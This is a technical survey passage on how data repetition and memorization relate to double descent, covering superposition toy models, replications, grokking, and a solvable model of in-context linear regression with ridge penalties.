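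Repeating only a small random subset helped too. When the researchers repeated 50,000 of the divisor problems 3,000 times, so that they made up a quarter of all training examples, the score rose from 37 to 69. Choosing the repeated examples carefully worked no better than choosing them at random. The method worked only when repeated and new examples appeared in the same batches.

Besides following exact rules, these tasks differ from web text in that learning can stall without repetition. In modular multiplication, accuracy stays flat for long periods and then jumps, and a model can use up its training budget before the first jump. Repeated examples may help it start learning, much as repeated keys did in the attention experiments by Zucchet and colleagues. By contrast, the overall loss of a language model trained on web text begins to fall almost at once. Repetition might still make individual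 skills appear sooner, but an average over all tokens would hardly show it.

Kim and colleagues ran a more practical test by continuing the pretraining of Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With a small batch size, the model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 34.5% after one pass and 35.8% after several. Extra weight decay didn't help, but an ensemble of eight models trained on the repeated data reached 40.6%, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The team describes this as a 17.5-fold saving in text. That comparison favors the ensemble, because the model trained on the full corpus used the original, larger batch size, and reducing the batch size alone had raised accuracy on the 4 billion tokens by almost four points.

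## A toy network that stores examples or features in superposition

The experiments so far measured memorization through losses and copying scores. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic trained a very small network to see how it represents memorized examples internally. The network stored the examples themselves when it was trained on only a few, and learned some of the patterns they were made from when it was trained on many thousands. In between, it did neither well, and its test loss peaked.

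The team wanted to know how a language model can recite long passages word for word. A model could set aside one neuron for each passage, but it would soon run out of neurons. It would need far fewer if many passages shared the same neurons, and this could work because the model hardly ever has to recite two passages at once.

### Five features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". In many networks, a feature seems to correspond to a direction in the space of hidden activations. The hidden vector is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles to each other.

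Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a network that has to reproduce its own input:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b).$$

The vector $x$ lists the values of $n$ features. The matrix $W$ compresses it into a hidden vector $h = Wx$ with only $m$ numbers, and $W^{T}$ expands $h$ back to $n$ numbers. Column $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction of feature $i$. The bias $b$ shifts each output up or down, and ReLU replaces negative outputs with zero.

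Suppose there are five features and two dimensions, and the five feature vectors point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. If only the first feature is on, with a value of 1, the hidden vector is $W_1$. When the feature vectors have length 1, each output before the bias is the cosine of an angle: 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The four outputs for the absent features are interference. ReLU removes the negative ones, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31s. The bias also weakens the correct output, but longer feature vectors make up for that. With a length of about 1.20 and a bias of about −0.45, the outputs are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0.

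The pentagon reproduces some inputs poorly. For a feature with a value of 0.5, the network outputs only 0.28. If two features that aren't neighbours are both on at full strength, it outputs zero for both of them and 0.45 for the absent feature between them. The pentagon is useful only if features are sparse, meaning that they are usually zero and rarely on together.

Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network on five features and found that the number it stored depended on how often the features were zero. When the features were usually nonzero, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and didn't store the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

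The ReLU is also essential. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that share one dimension. A linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of the variance as the features become rarer.

### The training data

Henighan and colleagues used the same network with 10,000 features. Each feature was zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, so a typical example had about ten active features. They then scaled every example to length 1, which makes examples easier to memorize.

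Two random examples have only about a 1% chance of sharing an active feature, and examples that share none are at right angles to each other. The team found that networks treat examples as features most clearly when the examples are at right angles and equally long, and chose the data to show the effect at its most extreme. Natural data would meet these conditions much less closely.

Elhage and colleagues trained on an unlimited supply of new examples. Henighan and colleagues instead fixed a training set of $T$ examples (not tokens) and used the whole set in each of 50,000 updates, so every run made 50,000 passes over its data. The loss was the squared difference between input and output, summed over features and averaged over examples. Weight decay was usually 0.01.

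Most of the drawings use a hidden size $m$ of 2. Such a narrow network is hard to train, so in some experiments the team trained several copies from different starting weights and kept the one with the lowest training loss. Even so, the stored examples occasionally ended up on two circles of different sizes instead of one, which the team attributes to a failure of training.

### How much of a dimension an example gets

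To compare examples with features, the team needed one measure that works for both. Elhage and colleagues had defined the dimensionality of a feature, the share of a dimension that it has to itself. Henighan and colleagues applied the same formula to the hidden vector $h_i = Wx_i$ of training example $i$:

$$D_i = \frac{\|h_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat h_i\cdot h_j)^2},$$

where $\hat h_i$ is $h_i$ scaled to length 1. The denominator adds up how far all the hidden vectors, including $h_i$ itself, extend along the direction of $h_i$. If no other vector extends that way, $D_i = 1$. If one other example points in exactly the opposite direction with the same length, the two share a dimension and each gets 1/2.

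Now take $T$ examples evenly spaced around a circle of radius $\rho$. The numerator is $\rho^2$. Each term in the denominator is $\rho^2$ times the squared cosine of an angle, and for three or more evenly spaced points the squared cosines average 1/2. Therefore

$$D_i = \frac{\rho^2}{\rho^2\,T/2} = \frac{2}{T}.$$

Five examples get 0.4 of a dimension each, and 30 examples get 0.067 each. The shares always add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The usual measure for features also gives 0.4 to each of five features arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

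### From examples to features

The networks fell into three regimes as $T$ increased. The boundaries below are approximate readings for $m = 2$, and they moved considerably in a replication.

| Training examples | Hidden vectors of the examples | Feature directions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 700 | A regular polygon with one corner per example | An irregular scatter |
| About 700 to 5,000 | Disordered | Disordered |
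| Above about 5,000 | Mostly at zero or along the arms of a pentagon | About five form a pentagon, the rest stay near zero |

In the first regime, the columns of $W$ look like noise. A pattern appears only when the training examples' hidden vectors are plotted, and the dimensionalities of these vectors closely follow $2/T$. Each direction represents one training example, which Henighan and colleagues call a data-point feature. They propose that a network overfits when it uses data-point features instead of features that generalize to new data, though they expect this explanation to be too simple for real networks.

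According to the team, a two-dimensional network with unlimited numerical precision could memorize any number of examples this way, provided that they are at right angles and equally long. The pentagon calculation shows how. The bias has to cancel the interference from the nearest neighbour on the circle, and the stored example has to come back at full strength. Both conditions hold if

$$\rho^2\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{T}\right) = 1.$$

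For large $T$, this makes the radius about $0.225\,T$.

| Training examples | Dimensionality of each | Radius for exact storage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 0.067 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 22 |
| 700 | 0.003 | 158 |

The vectors have to be longer to keep neighbours apart as the circle gets more crowded. In the trained networks, the vectors' lengths varied widely with the size of the training set, but they peaked at around 30 examples. Beyond that, the networks presumably stored the examples only approximately, since weight decay penalizes long vectors and the examples are no longer all at right angles. With 700 examples, each one shares an active feature with about seven others.

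In the third regime, the network does much the same with real features, arranging about five of the 10,000 in a pentagon and largely ignoring the rest. About 99.5% of examples contain none of these five, so their hidden vectors are close to zero. Nearly all the others contain exactly one, so their hidden vectors lie along a line from the pentagon's center to a corner.

The five features' dimensionalities were clearly below 2/5. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the 9,995 neglected features, whose vectors are short but not quite zero. If each were 1% as long as the vectors that form the pentagon, together they would raise the denominator in the dimensionality formula from 2.5 to about 3 and lower each of the five features' dimensionality from 0.40 to 0.33.

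#### Why only a handful of features

The network favours five of the 10,000 features, even though all are equally common and equally important. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found the same split in this type of network with unlimited data. An ignored feature adds a fixed amount to the loss, but represented features interfere with each other, so a narrow network does better by representing a few features well than by representing all of them badly.

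As they widened the network, it represented more features, until at a critical width it represented all of them. That width grows roughly as

$$\bar E\,\ln\frac{n}{\bar E},$$

where $\bar E$ is the average number of active features in an example. For Henighan and colleagues' data, this is $10 \times \ln 1000 \approx 69$ dimensions, up to a constant factor. Two dimensions are far too few.

The number five is less fundamental. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, analysed the two-dimensional network for data in which exactly one feature is on at a time. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero and training can slow down. With six features, a hexagon has a loss of 0.048, lower than the 0.069 of a pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature.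 In their runs, the loss often stayed level while the network held one arrangement, then dropped suddenly when the network moved to another. Henighan and colleagues give reasons to expect about five features with their own data, but the network's final shape may also depend on how training went.

#### Is the disordered middle just bad training?

Training in two dimensions often fails, but a related model that doesn't use gradient descent suggests that the disorder in the middle regime isn't just a result of gradient descent getting stuck. *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (Negri, Lauditi and colleagues, 2023) studies a Hopfield network, an older kind of memory model with $N$ units that each take the value 1 or −1. A fixed rule sets the connections between units directly from the training patterns. The network has stored a pattern if it returns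 to that pattern after someone flips a few units. It can store about $0.138N$ unrelated patterns, or 276 with 2,000 units.

Negri and colleagues built their patterns from a smaller set of shared features, adding the features with random weights and keeping only the signs. As they increased the number of patterns, the network went through three phases:

1. It could recall the patterns.
2. It settled into states that resembled neither patterns nor features.
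3. It could recall the features, although it had never received them directly.

The third phase appears only if there are fewer than about $0.138N$ features. With very many patterns, the random weights average out, and the connections become the same as if the network had stored the features themselves. The calculations agreed well with simulations.

A disordered stage between storing examples and storing features can therefore occur without a training failure. The comparison is limited because Negri and colleagues calculated which states the network can recall, not its error on new data.

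### A peak without label noise

For each training set size, Henighan and colleagues trained four networks on different random examples and averaged their test losses. The average loss had a clear bump at the transition between storing examples and storing features. They identify this bump as double descent in the amount of data.

For $m = 2$, the bump was small. A network that always outputs zeros has a loss of exactly 1, because every input has length 1. The loss peaked at about 1.01, so the worst networks did only about 1% worse than that. The best networks can't have done much better than outputting zeros. Five features account for only 0.05% of the squared length of an average input, and predicting the average value of the others helps slightly more, so the lowest possible loss is about 0.999.

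These numbers also leave almost no room for an initial fall in test loss, which the strict definition of double descent requires. If an idealized network has stored three or 30 examples exactly, it outputs zero for nearly every new input, which again means a loss of 1. The two-dimensional networks do clearly show the surprising part of the pattern, where more data first makes the test loss worse and then better.

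The image classifiers described earlier had a clearer peak when some labels were wrong. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports the same for small networks trained on handwritten digits, and suggests that mislabeled images already in CIFAR-10 can cause a peak without added label noise.

The toy network is trained to reproduce its input, so there is no label noise. Henighan and colleagues attribute the peak to compression. The network can't pass ten thousand features through two dimensions without error, and the part of the target that it can't reproduce, about 99.9%, acts as noise. This matches the analysis of least squares, in which a deterministic pattern that the model can't express is enough to cause a peak.

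The explanation covers the source of the noise but not how it reaches new inputs. It probably reaches them through shared features. With 30 stored examples, a new input shares an active feature with 0.3 of them on average, and with 3,000 it shares one with about 30. Each shared feature moves the hidden vector toward a stored example. If enough of them move it in the same direction, the network outputs parts of examples that have little to do with the input, and the error is larger than if it had output nothing. Long vectors make these errors larger because the network applies the same weights twice, once to compress the input and once to expand it, so doubling every weight quadruples the output before the bias is added.

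### Network size, weight decay and training time

To test whether the 1% peak was peculiar to a network with two hidden dimensions, the team varied the hidden size $m$ and the number of examples $T$, trained four networks for each combination and mapped the average test loss. More examples raised the loss in some regions of the map, and a larger network raised it in others. Double descent therefore also occurred with more than two dimensions, and it appeared in model size as well as in the amount of data. Training also gave much more consistent results with more than three dimensions, so the peak probably doesn't come from failed optimization.

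The team tested the effect of the training settings on networks with $m = 4$. Lowering the weight decay made the bump larger, and raising it to 1.0, a drastic setting, removed the bump. The amount of shrinkage depends on both the decay and the sum of the learning rates, which is about 25 over a full run. A weight that received no gradient from the training data would keep about 78% of its starting value with the usual decay of 0.01, and almost none of it with a decay of 1.0.

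Strong decay should make exact storage especially difficult, because storing examples exactly requires long vectors when the circle is crowded. The result agrees with the regression theory, in which a well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak. It also demonstrates the effect more directly than the language-model experiments with tuned weight decay, because here the team first showed that there was a peak to remove.

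Longer training made the bump larger. Each point on these curves is the loss of a finished network, so the result doesn't show how the loss changed during any one run. But it shows no sign of the late recovery that defines epoch-wise double descent, even though the standard runs made more than five times as many passes over the data as the longest language-model runs described earlier.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who repeated the experiments, noticed that some networks in the middle regime, such as one trained on 10,000 examples, learned real features early in training but lost them by the end. This suggests why extra training might hurt. Stopping such a run early might preserve the features, which would fit the general finding that early stopping hides double descent.

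### Replications

Henighan and colleagues published two outside replications alongside their paper. In one, Jermyn repeated the two-dimensional experiment from the written description. He found the same three regimes and similar-looking arrangements of examples and features, but his numbers were very different from theirs.

| | Original | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Middle regime begins | About 700 examples | About 100 |
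| Feature regime begins | About 5,000 examples | About 20,000 |
| Highest test loss | About 1.01 | Up to 5,000 |

A squared error of 5,000 means that the outputs were typically about 70 times as long as the inputs. The largest biases in Jermyn's networks were also about three times as large as those in the original. He got the same result in several runs and couldn't find the cause. Henighan and colleagues suspected a difference in some training setting but didn't identify it either. They weren't very concerned, because they cared whether the transition exists, not exactly where it falls.

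That is fair for the existence of the three regimes, but not for the height of the peak, which an unknown difference between two supposedly identical setups changed by a factor of about 5,000. The position of the transition also moved, though in further runs Jermyn linked the start of the feature regime to how often each feature appears in the training set.

Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, changed the setup to use 1,000 features instead of 10,000 and made each one ten times as likely to be active, so each example still had about ten active features. Double descent appeared again, with very similar arrangements of features and hidden vectors, at training sets about a tenth of the size. He also found it with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU between the two layers. He tentatively concluded that double descent is fairly regular and should appear in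 many settings.

The original team had to tune training carefully to get its results, and full-batch updates, a falling learning rate and many training steps seemed important to them. Hobbhahn's variations suggest that double descent itself needs less careful tuning, at least in small networks trained on artificial, sparse data.

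## When the toy network switches, and whether real networks do the same

The original toy networks began to store real features at about 5,000 training examples, and Jermyn's began at about 20,000. Jermyn asked what determines this point, and Henighan and colleagues suggested two possible answers. They published his tests of both alongside their paper.

### What moves the switch

The first possibility was that the network switches when it can no longer store examples. Strong weight decay makes it harder to store many examples, so if this were right, the switch should happen at smaller training sets. Jermyn trained networks with different amounts of decay and looked for the sudden jump in feature dimensionality that marks the switch. The jump stayed at the same training set size, which counts against this explanation.

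The other possibility was that a feature has to appear several times, in different combinations, before the network can distinguish it from the features that appear with it. If each feature is active with probability $p$, a training set of $T$ examples contains it about $Tp$ times, so the switch should come at a fixed value of $Tp$. Jermyn varied $p$ widely, and the switch came when each feature had appeared roughly 10 times.

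In the standard data, where $p = 0.001$, that means about 10,000 examples. The switches at 5,000 and 20,000 examples correspond to 5 and 20 appearances, both within a factor of two of the rule.

The rule works less well for networks with more hidden dimensions, whose curves don't line up as neatly. It also doesn't explain why the largest feature dimensionalities shrink as the training set grows beyond the switch. Jermyn thought other factors might be involved.

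### A second look at the middle regime

Six months later, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan returned to the disordered networks between the two regimes. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, a collection of preliminary results like those shared at a lab meeting, they concluded that the disorder came from failed training. When they tried a range of learning rates, they found that memorizing networks had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, and networks that stored real features had the lowest loss beyond that. The change is abrupt because the two solutions are still distinct at the point where their losses cross.

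The way the networks memorized did change gradually. Above about 1,000 examples, too many examples share features for the network to store each one exactly, so it stores clusters of related examples instead.

The Hopfield model showed that a disordered stage can occur without gradient descent, but gradient descent seems to have been the main cause in the toy network. The finding also changes the meaning of the rule of 10 appearances, which now seems to mark the point where ordinary training starts to find the features. Between roughly 10,000 and 500,000 examples, the original networks learned real features even though memorizing would have fitted their training data better. Learning the features seems to become the best way to lower the training loss only at around 500,000 examples, when each feature has appeared about 500 times.

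The update compares the solutions by training loss, so it doesn't show how better training would affect the peak in test loss. The peak might move to much larger training sets. It probably wouldn't disappear, since wider networks that trained reliably had one too.

### When a repeated example replaces a feature

Jermyn also repeated individual examples within the training set. Two or three copies made no visible difference, but the network stored the repeated example alongside real features when there were more copies.

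He explained this by comparing how much each option lowers the total loss. Let $N$ be the number of features in the data (not the number of parameters, as in earlier formulas), and let $A$ be the typical strength of an active feature.

1. A feature appears in about $Tp$ examples, so learning it perfectly gains about $ATp$.
2. An example contains about $Np$ active features, so storing it perfectly gains about $ANp$ for each copy, or $RANp$ for $R$ copies.
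3. Storing the example gains more when $RANp > ATp$, which simplifies to $R > T/N$.

Suppose there are 30,000 training examples and 10,000 features, each active with probability $p = 0.001$. Each feature then appears about 30 times. An example has about 10 active features, so three copies of it also contain about 30 feature appearances. A fourth copy raises that to about 40, which makes the example worth more than any one feature.

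The argument ignores constant factors, so Jermyn compared it with networks trained on data containing one repeated example. As a rough test, he counted the example as stored if its dimensionality was in the top 0.1%. When $T/N$ was large, the boundary between stored and not stored followed $R = 0.4\,T/N$, though the results were noisy. By this formula, one example among a million would need about 40 copies. When $T/N$ was small, networks needed more than $T/N$ copies to store the example.

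Jermyn's formula doesn't depend on how sparse the features are, but his experiment couldn't fully test this. He used 10,000 features with $p = 0.001$ and 1,000 features with $p = 0.01$, so each example had about 10 active features in both cases. A rule based on how often each feature appears, $R = 0.04\,Tp$, would have fit his results equally well.

In one run, a single example appeared five times among 30,000. The network stored that example and four features, instead of the five features it would normally have arranged in a pentagon. When several examples were repeated, each took the place of one feature. With more than five, the network stored five of them and none of the usual features. Some networks near the boundary stored a repeated example for a while and then dropped it, much as others learned real features early in training and later lost them.

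This suggests how a repetition peak could arise. Suppose that repeated examples fill a tenth of a training set of 100,000, and that the data has 10,000 features. By Jermyn's line, storing the repeated examples becomes worthwhile at about four copies each, when there are 2,500 distinct ones for five places. They could displace every feature until the repeat count passes 2,000, when fewer than five distinct examples remain. At 10,000 copies, the one remaining example can displace only one feature. The damage would be greatest over a wide middle range of repeat counts. This extrapolates from the rule, and Jermyn's runs didn't test it.

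The rule also scales differently from the peak in language models. Under the rule, the number of copies needed grows in proportion to the data, and network size isn't included. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, the worst repeat count depended on model size and hardly at all on the amount of data.

One possible reason is that text has no fixed number of features. A longer corpus contains more rare patterns, and if $N$ grew in proportion to $T$, the threshold would stay the same. Another possible reason is that the toy networks made 50,000 passes over their data, so it hardly mattered how quickly they memorized it.

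### Looking for memorized examples in a digit classifier

Researchers usually don't know which features a real network uses, but they do know its training examples. Olah used this to look for memorized examples in a network with 512 hidden units, trained to recognize the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. Since a memorized digit probably also activates some shared features, he looked for the direction $v$ in which it stands out most from the others:

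$$D_i^{*} = \max_v \frac{(v\cdot h_i)^2}{\sum_j (v\cdot h_j)^2},$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden vector of example $i$. An example with a direction entirely to itself scores 1.

The scores add up to the number of working hidden units, so with 512 units and 60,000 training images the average is at most about 0.009. Most images had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times as high, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah was tempted to conclude that the network had memorized them, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

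Hobbhahn reproduced the curve in *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension* and found several reasons for caution:

- The curve barely changed between a randomly initialized network and a trained one, and the images stayed in nearly the same order.
- Weight decay had almost no effect, although it should discourage memorization.
- Images that the network misclassified were spread evenly across the scores.
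- A calculation that hadn't finished converging still gave a plausible-looking curve, which could lead to false conclusions.

The first result is a serious problem, because a network can't have memorized anything before training. The formula helps explain it. If the hidden vectors span the whole space, the maximum is

$$D_i^{*} = h_i^{T}\Big(\sum_j h_j h_j^{T}\Big)^{-1} h_i,$$

which statisticians call leverage. It measures how unusual a hidden vector is compared with the rest. A strange digit can produce an unusual vector even in a random network, so a high score can't by itself show that training gave the digit special treatment. In the toy network, the same measure did reflect the switch from storing examples to storing features, which Hobbhahn considered mild evidence in its favour.

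### Competing circuits

Other researchers have studied the same switch through grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones until much later in training. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) argue in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that both phenomena occur when a network memorizes before it learns a pattern that generalizes well but takes longer to learn. This is close to Stephenson's explanation of the second fall in test error.

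Davies and colleagues tested this with small transformers that learned division modulo 97. Early on, the transformers learned that zero divided by anything is zero, which raised test accuracy slightly. Accuracy on the other problems then fell below chance as the networks memorized the training examples, and eventually rose. The test loss fell, rose sharply and fell again, both during training and as the networks became wider. This is clear double descent in a transformer, though on arithmetic instead of text. The researchers' mathematical model can reproduce such curves, but it assumes, without explaining why, that the slowly learned pattern eventually dominates.

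*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on an explanation by Varma and colleagues. A network can answer its training problems with a memorizing circuit or a generalizing one, and weight decay favours whichever needs smaller weights. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows, but the generalizing circuit does not. Above a critical dataset size, weight decay therefore favours the generalizing circuit.

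This is compatible with Jermyn's finding that weight decay didn't change when the network switched. Stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits, so it needn't change the point at which the two penalties are equal.

Huang and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and found that wider networks could memorize more examples but had a lower critical dataset size, the size above which learning the rule is more efficient than memorizing. A narrow network can't memorize every example, so it has to learn some of the rule. A medium one can memorize them all efficiently, while in a wide one learning the rule becomes more efficient. Double descent should therefore appear only when there are few examples, and their results, averaged over 11 runs, matched this prediction.

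| Training examples | Accuracy on new problems as width increases |
|---|---|
| 2,600 | Rises, drops to zero at widths 24 to 40, partly recovers |
| 3,000 | Generally rises, with a dip at widths 28 to 36 |
| 4,000 or 5,000 | Rises steadily |

A harder problem, $(a+b)^2$ modulo 113, produced a deeper dip with 3,000 examples, as they had predicted.

The last experiment by Huang and colleagues resembles training with a repeated pool. They mixed 3,000 addition problems with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems with random answers, which the network could only memorize. The network had to be about 1,570 times larger to learn the addition rule than it did without the subtraction problems. Huang and colleagues suggest that only a much larger network has enough parameters left over to learn the rule. But doubling the number of random answers made little difference to the size required, which is hard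 to explain if the problem was a shortage of parameters. Interference between the two tasks seems more likely, especially since giving them separate parameters reduced the size required.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) questions whether the two kinds of circuit compete. In language models that had memorized wrong answers to reasoning problems, the circuits for memorization appeared to contain those for general reasoning. The models memorized by building on what they had already learned, and the wrong answers did little harm to their performance on new problems. If language models memorize repeated text in the same way, the memorized text wouldn't have to replace general features, though it does in the toy network.

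### Evidence from language models

In a LessWrong discussion of the toy-model paper, Olah described the simplest data-point feature a language model might have. It would switch on when the preceding tokens exactly matched one passage and predict that passage's next token. Another participant objected that a Bible verse quoted in many documents is a real feature of the language, not just an accident of the training set. Jermyn's rule also blurs the distinction between data points and features, since an example that appears often enough is as useful for the network to represent as a feature.

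*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) provides the closest evidence for example-specific directions. It examines how sharply the loss rises when a model's weights move in different directions. Each memorized example has some very steep directions, but these differ between examples, so averaged over many examples they look flatter than the directions that support general abilities, which are moderately steep for every example. This held in language and vision models. The result fits the idea that each memorized example has its own directions, but these are directions in the weights, while the toy network's data-point features are directions in its hidden activations.

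Superposition itself has a firmer connection to language models, through their ordinary scaling. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the geometric fact that if far more than $m$ vectors of equal length share an $m$-dimensional space, at least one pair must overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$. The loss from interference depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls roughly as $1/m$, and doubling the width $m$ roughly halves it.

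Liu and colleagues found that the size-dependent part of the loss fell as $m^{-0.91}$ in four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues later found that the $1/m$ decline begins only once a toy network is wide enough to represent every feature. Both results concern smooth improvement with fresh data. Liu and colleagues trained their toy networks on new examples at every step, so the networks had no training set to memorize and a peak would not be expected.

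*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing what competes for space. In its simplified regression model, a network of limited width keeps the features that lower the average loss most. A feature's effect on the loss depends on how common it is and how much it contributes. Jermyn compared examples with features in much the same way.

They then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted small artificial tasks, such as comparing symbols according to a hidden order, at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks well enough to solve new instances. When the same number of instances came in widely spaced groups, models learned less, apparently because updates from the ordinary text between groups overwrote what they had learned.

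The gradients supported this explanation. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text had an average similarity of 0.10 to the direction that mattered for the comparison task, though this varied widely between batches. With 1 billion parameters, the average was close to zero. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues also suggest that remembering individual instances for longer can help a model find the general rule, so memorization may support learning as well as compete with it.

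These experiments measured features of whole tasks, not data-point features, which represent single examples. No one has yet shown that data-point features cause the repetition peak in language models. The peak alone doesn't suggest that they do, because linear regression with duplicated examples also has one, and it has no hidden layer to store features in. A direct test would be to look for directions that respond to single repeated documents, then check whether models trained at the worst repeat count have lost more of their general features to these directions than models on either side of the peak.

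## In-context regression: a double descent that can be calculated

In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer that learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. They calculated where its interpolation threshold lies and how high its loss should rise there, which nobody can do for a language model.

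### Learning a rule from the prompt

Each training sequence contains $\ell$ input-output pairs followed by one more input, and the model has to predict the missing output. All the outputs in a sequence follow one linear rule,

$$y_i = w\cdot x_i + \text{noise},$$

where each input $x_i$ and the task vector $w$ are lists of $d$ random numbers. With two dimensions and no noise, a sequence might show that (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives −1, then ask about (2, 1). The task vector must be (3, −1), so the answer is 5. Other sequences have other task vectors, so the model can't just store one rule in its weights. It has to work out the rule from the pairs. This is a narrower sense of in-context learning than the one used for induction heads, which covered any benefit from earlier text.

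Ordinary transformers can learn to do this. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 9.5-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional rules, using a new random rule in every prompt. After 32 million prompts, it predicted almost as well as least squares. On a scale where always answering zero scores 1, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Picking the best of the 32 million training rules would have given an error of about 0.2, so the model can't simply have been looking up rules it had seen before.

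### Why attention reduces to ridge regression

A full transformer is too complicated to solve on paper. Lu and colleagues kept a single attention layer and removed the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1. They also dropped parameters that don't affect the output or shouldn't help when the data have no special direction. The main part of the prediction that remains is

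$$\hat y = x^{T}\,\Gamma\,\hat w, \qquad \hat w = \frac{d}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} y_i x_i,$$

where $x$ is the new input and $\Gamma$ is a $d \times d$ matrix that combines the layer's learned weights. The prediction takes three steps:

1. The layer multiplies each input by its output and averages the results. Inputs that point along $w$ tend to have positive outputs, and inputs that point the other way tend to have negative ones, so the average is a rough estimate of $w$.
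2. The matrix $\Gamma$ corrects this estimate, for example by shrinking it when there are few pairs.
3. The dot product of the corrected estimate with the new input gives the prediction.

With a very long context, the estimate is so good that the model would do well without training, using the identity matrix as $\Gamma$.

Written out in full, the prediction is a sum of terms $\Gamma_{ab}\,x_a\,\hat w_b$. For any given sequence, the products $x_a\hat w_b$ are known numbers, so each training sequence gives one linear equation for the $d^2$ unknown entries of $\Gamma$. Lu and colleagues choose the entries that minimize the squared error plus a ridge penalty. Pretraining is therefore an ordinary ridge regression with $d^2$ coefficients, and the interpolation threshold is at $n = d^2$ training sequences. (Their version has another $d$ parameters for the average squared output, which make little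 difference when $d$ is large.)

With 100 dimensions, the threshold is at about 10,000 sequences. Longer sequences don't move it. The model trains only on the last output of each sequence, so even a sequence with 1,000 pairs gives only one equation.

### The learning curve

Let $\tau = n/d^2$ be the number of training sequences relative to the threshold (not the training time, as in the formula for ensembles). Let $\rho$ be the variance of the noise, on a scale where the noiseless outputs have variance 1. For large $d$, many distinct tasks and long contexts, the test error on new tasks approaches

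$$1-\tau+\frac{\rho}{1-\tau}\quad(\tau<1),\qquad\qquad \frac{\rho\,\tau}{\tau-1}\quad(\tau>1).$$

These are Nakkiran's least-squares formulas with $d^2$ coefficients instead of $d$, plus the unavoidable noise $\rho$. The table shows the error for $\rho = 0.1$.

| $\tau$ | Training sequences if $d = 100$ | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.70 |
| 0.68 | 6,800 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 1.10 |
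| 1.1 | 11,000 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.20 |

The first minimum is at $\tau = 1-\sqrt\rho$, or about 0.68, where the error is $2\sqrt\rho$. Between $\tau = 0.9$ and $\tau = 1.1$, the trained model does worse than a model that always answers zero, which has an error of $1+\rho = 1.10$. The error doesn't fall below its first minimum until about $\tau = 1.19$, so a developer with 6,800 sequences would need about 11,900 to get a better model.

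This is double descent in the strict sense, with the amount of data as the variable. However, the first fall depends on the noise. If $\rho$ is 1 or more, the error rises from the beginning.

The error also diverges at the threshold when the test sequences come from tasks used in training, so difficulty with new tasks can't be the only cause of the peak. Part of the derivation is heuristic, but simulations with $d = 100$ agreed with the derived curves.

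### How a ridge penalty lowers the peak

Lu and colleagues also derived the error for any ridge strength $\lambda$. With many tasks and long contexts, their formula simplifies to

$$\frac{\rho+\left(\dfrac{\xi}{1+\xi}\right)^2}{1-\dfrac{1}{\tau(1+\xi)^2}}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad \frac{\xi}{1+\xi}-\frac{\tau\lambda}{\xi}=1-\tau.$$

The number $\xi$ is an effective ridge, which includes the shrinkage caused by having too little data. Without a ridge penalty, $\xi$ is zero at the threshold, so the denominator is zero and the error diverges. Any positive $\lambda$ keeps $\xi$ above zero there.

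The next table uses $\rho = 0.1$ again. The best penalty for ordinary regression, given earlier, becomes $\lambda = \rho/\tau$ in this notation.

| $\tau$ | Error with $\lambda = 0.01$ | Error with the best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 1.1 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

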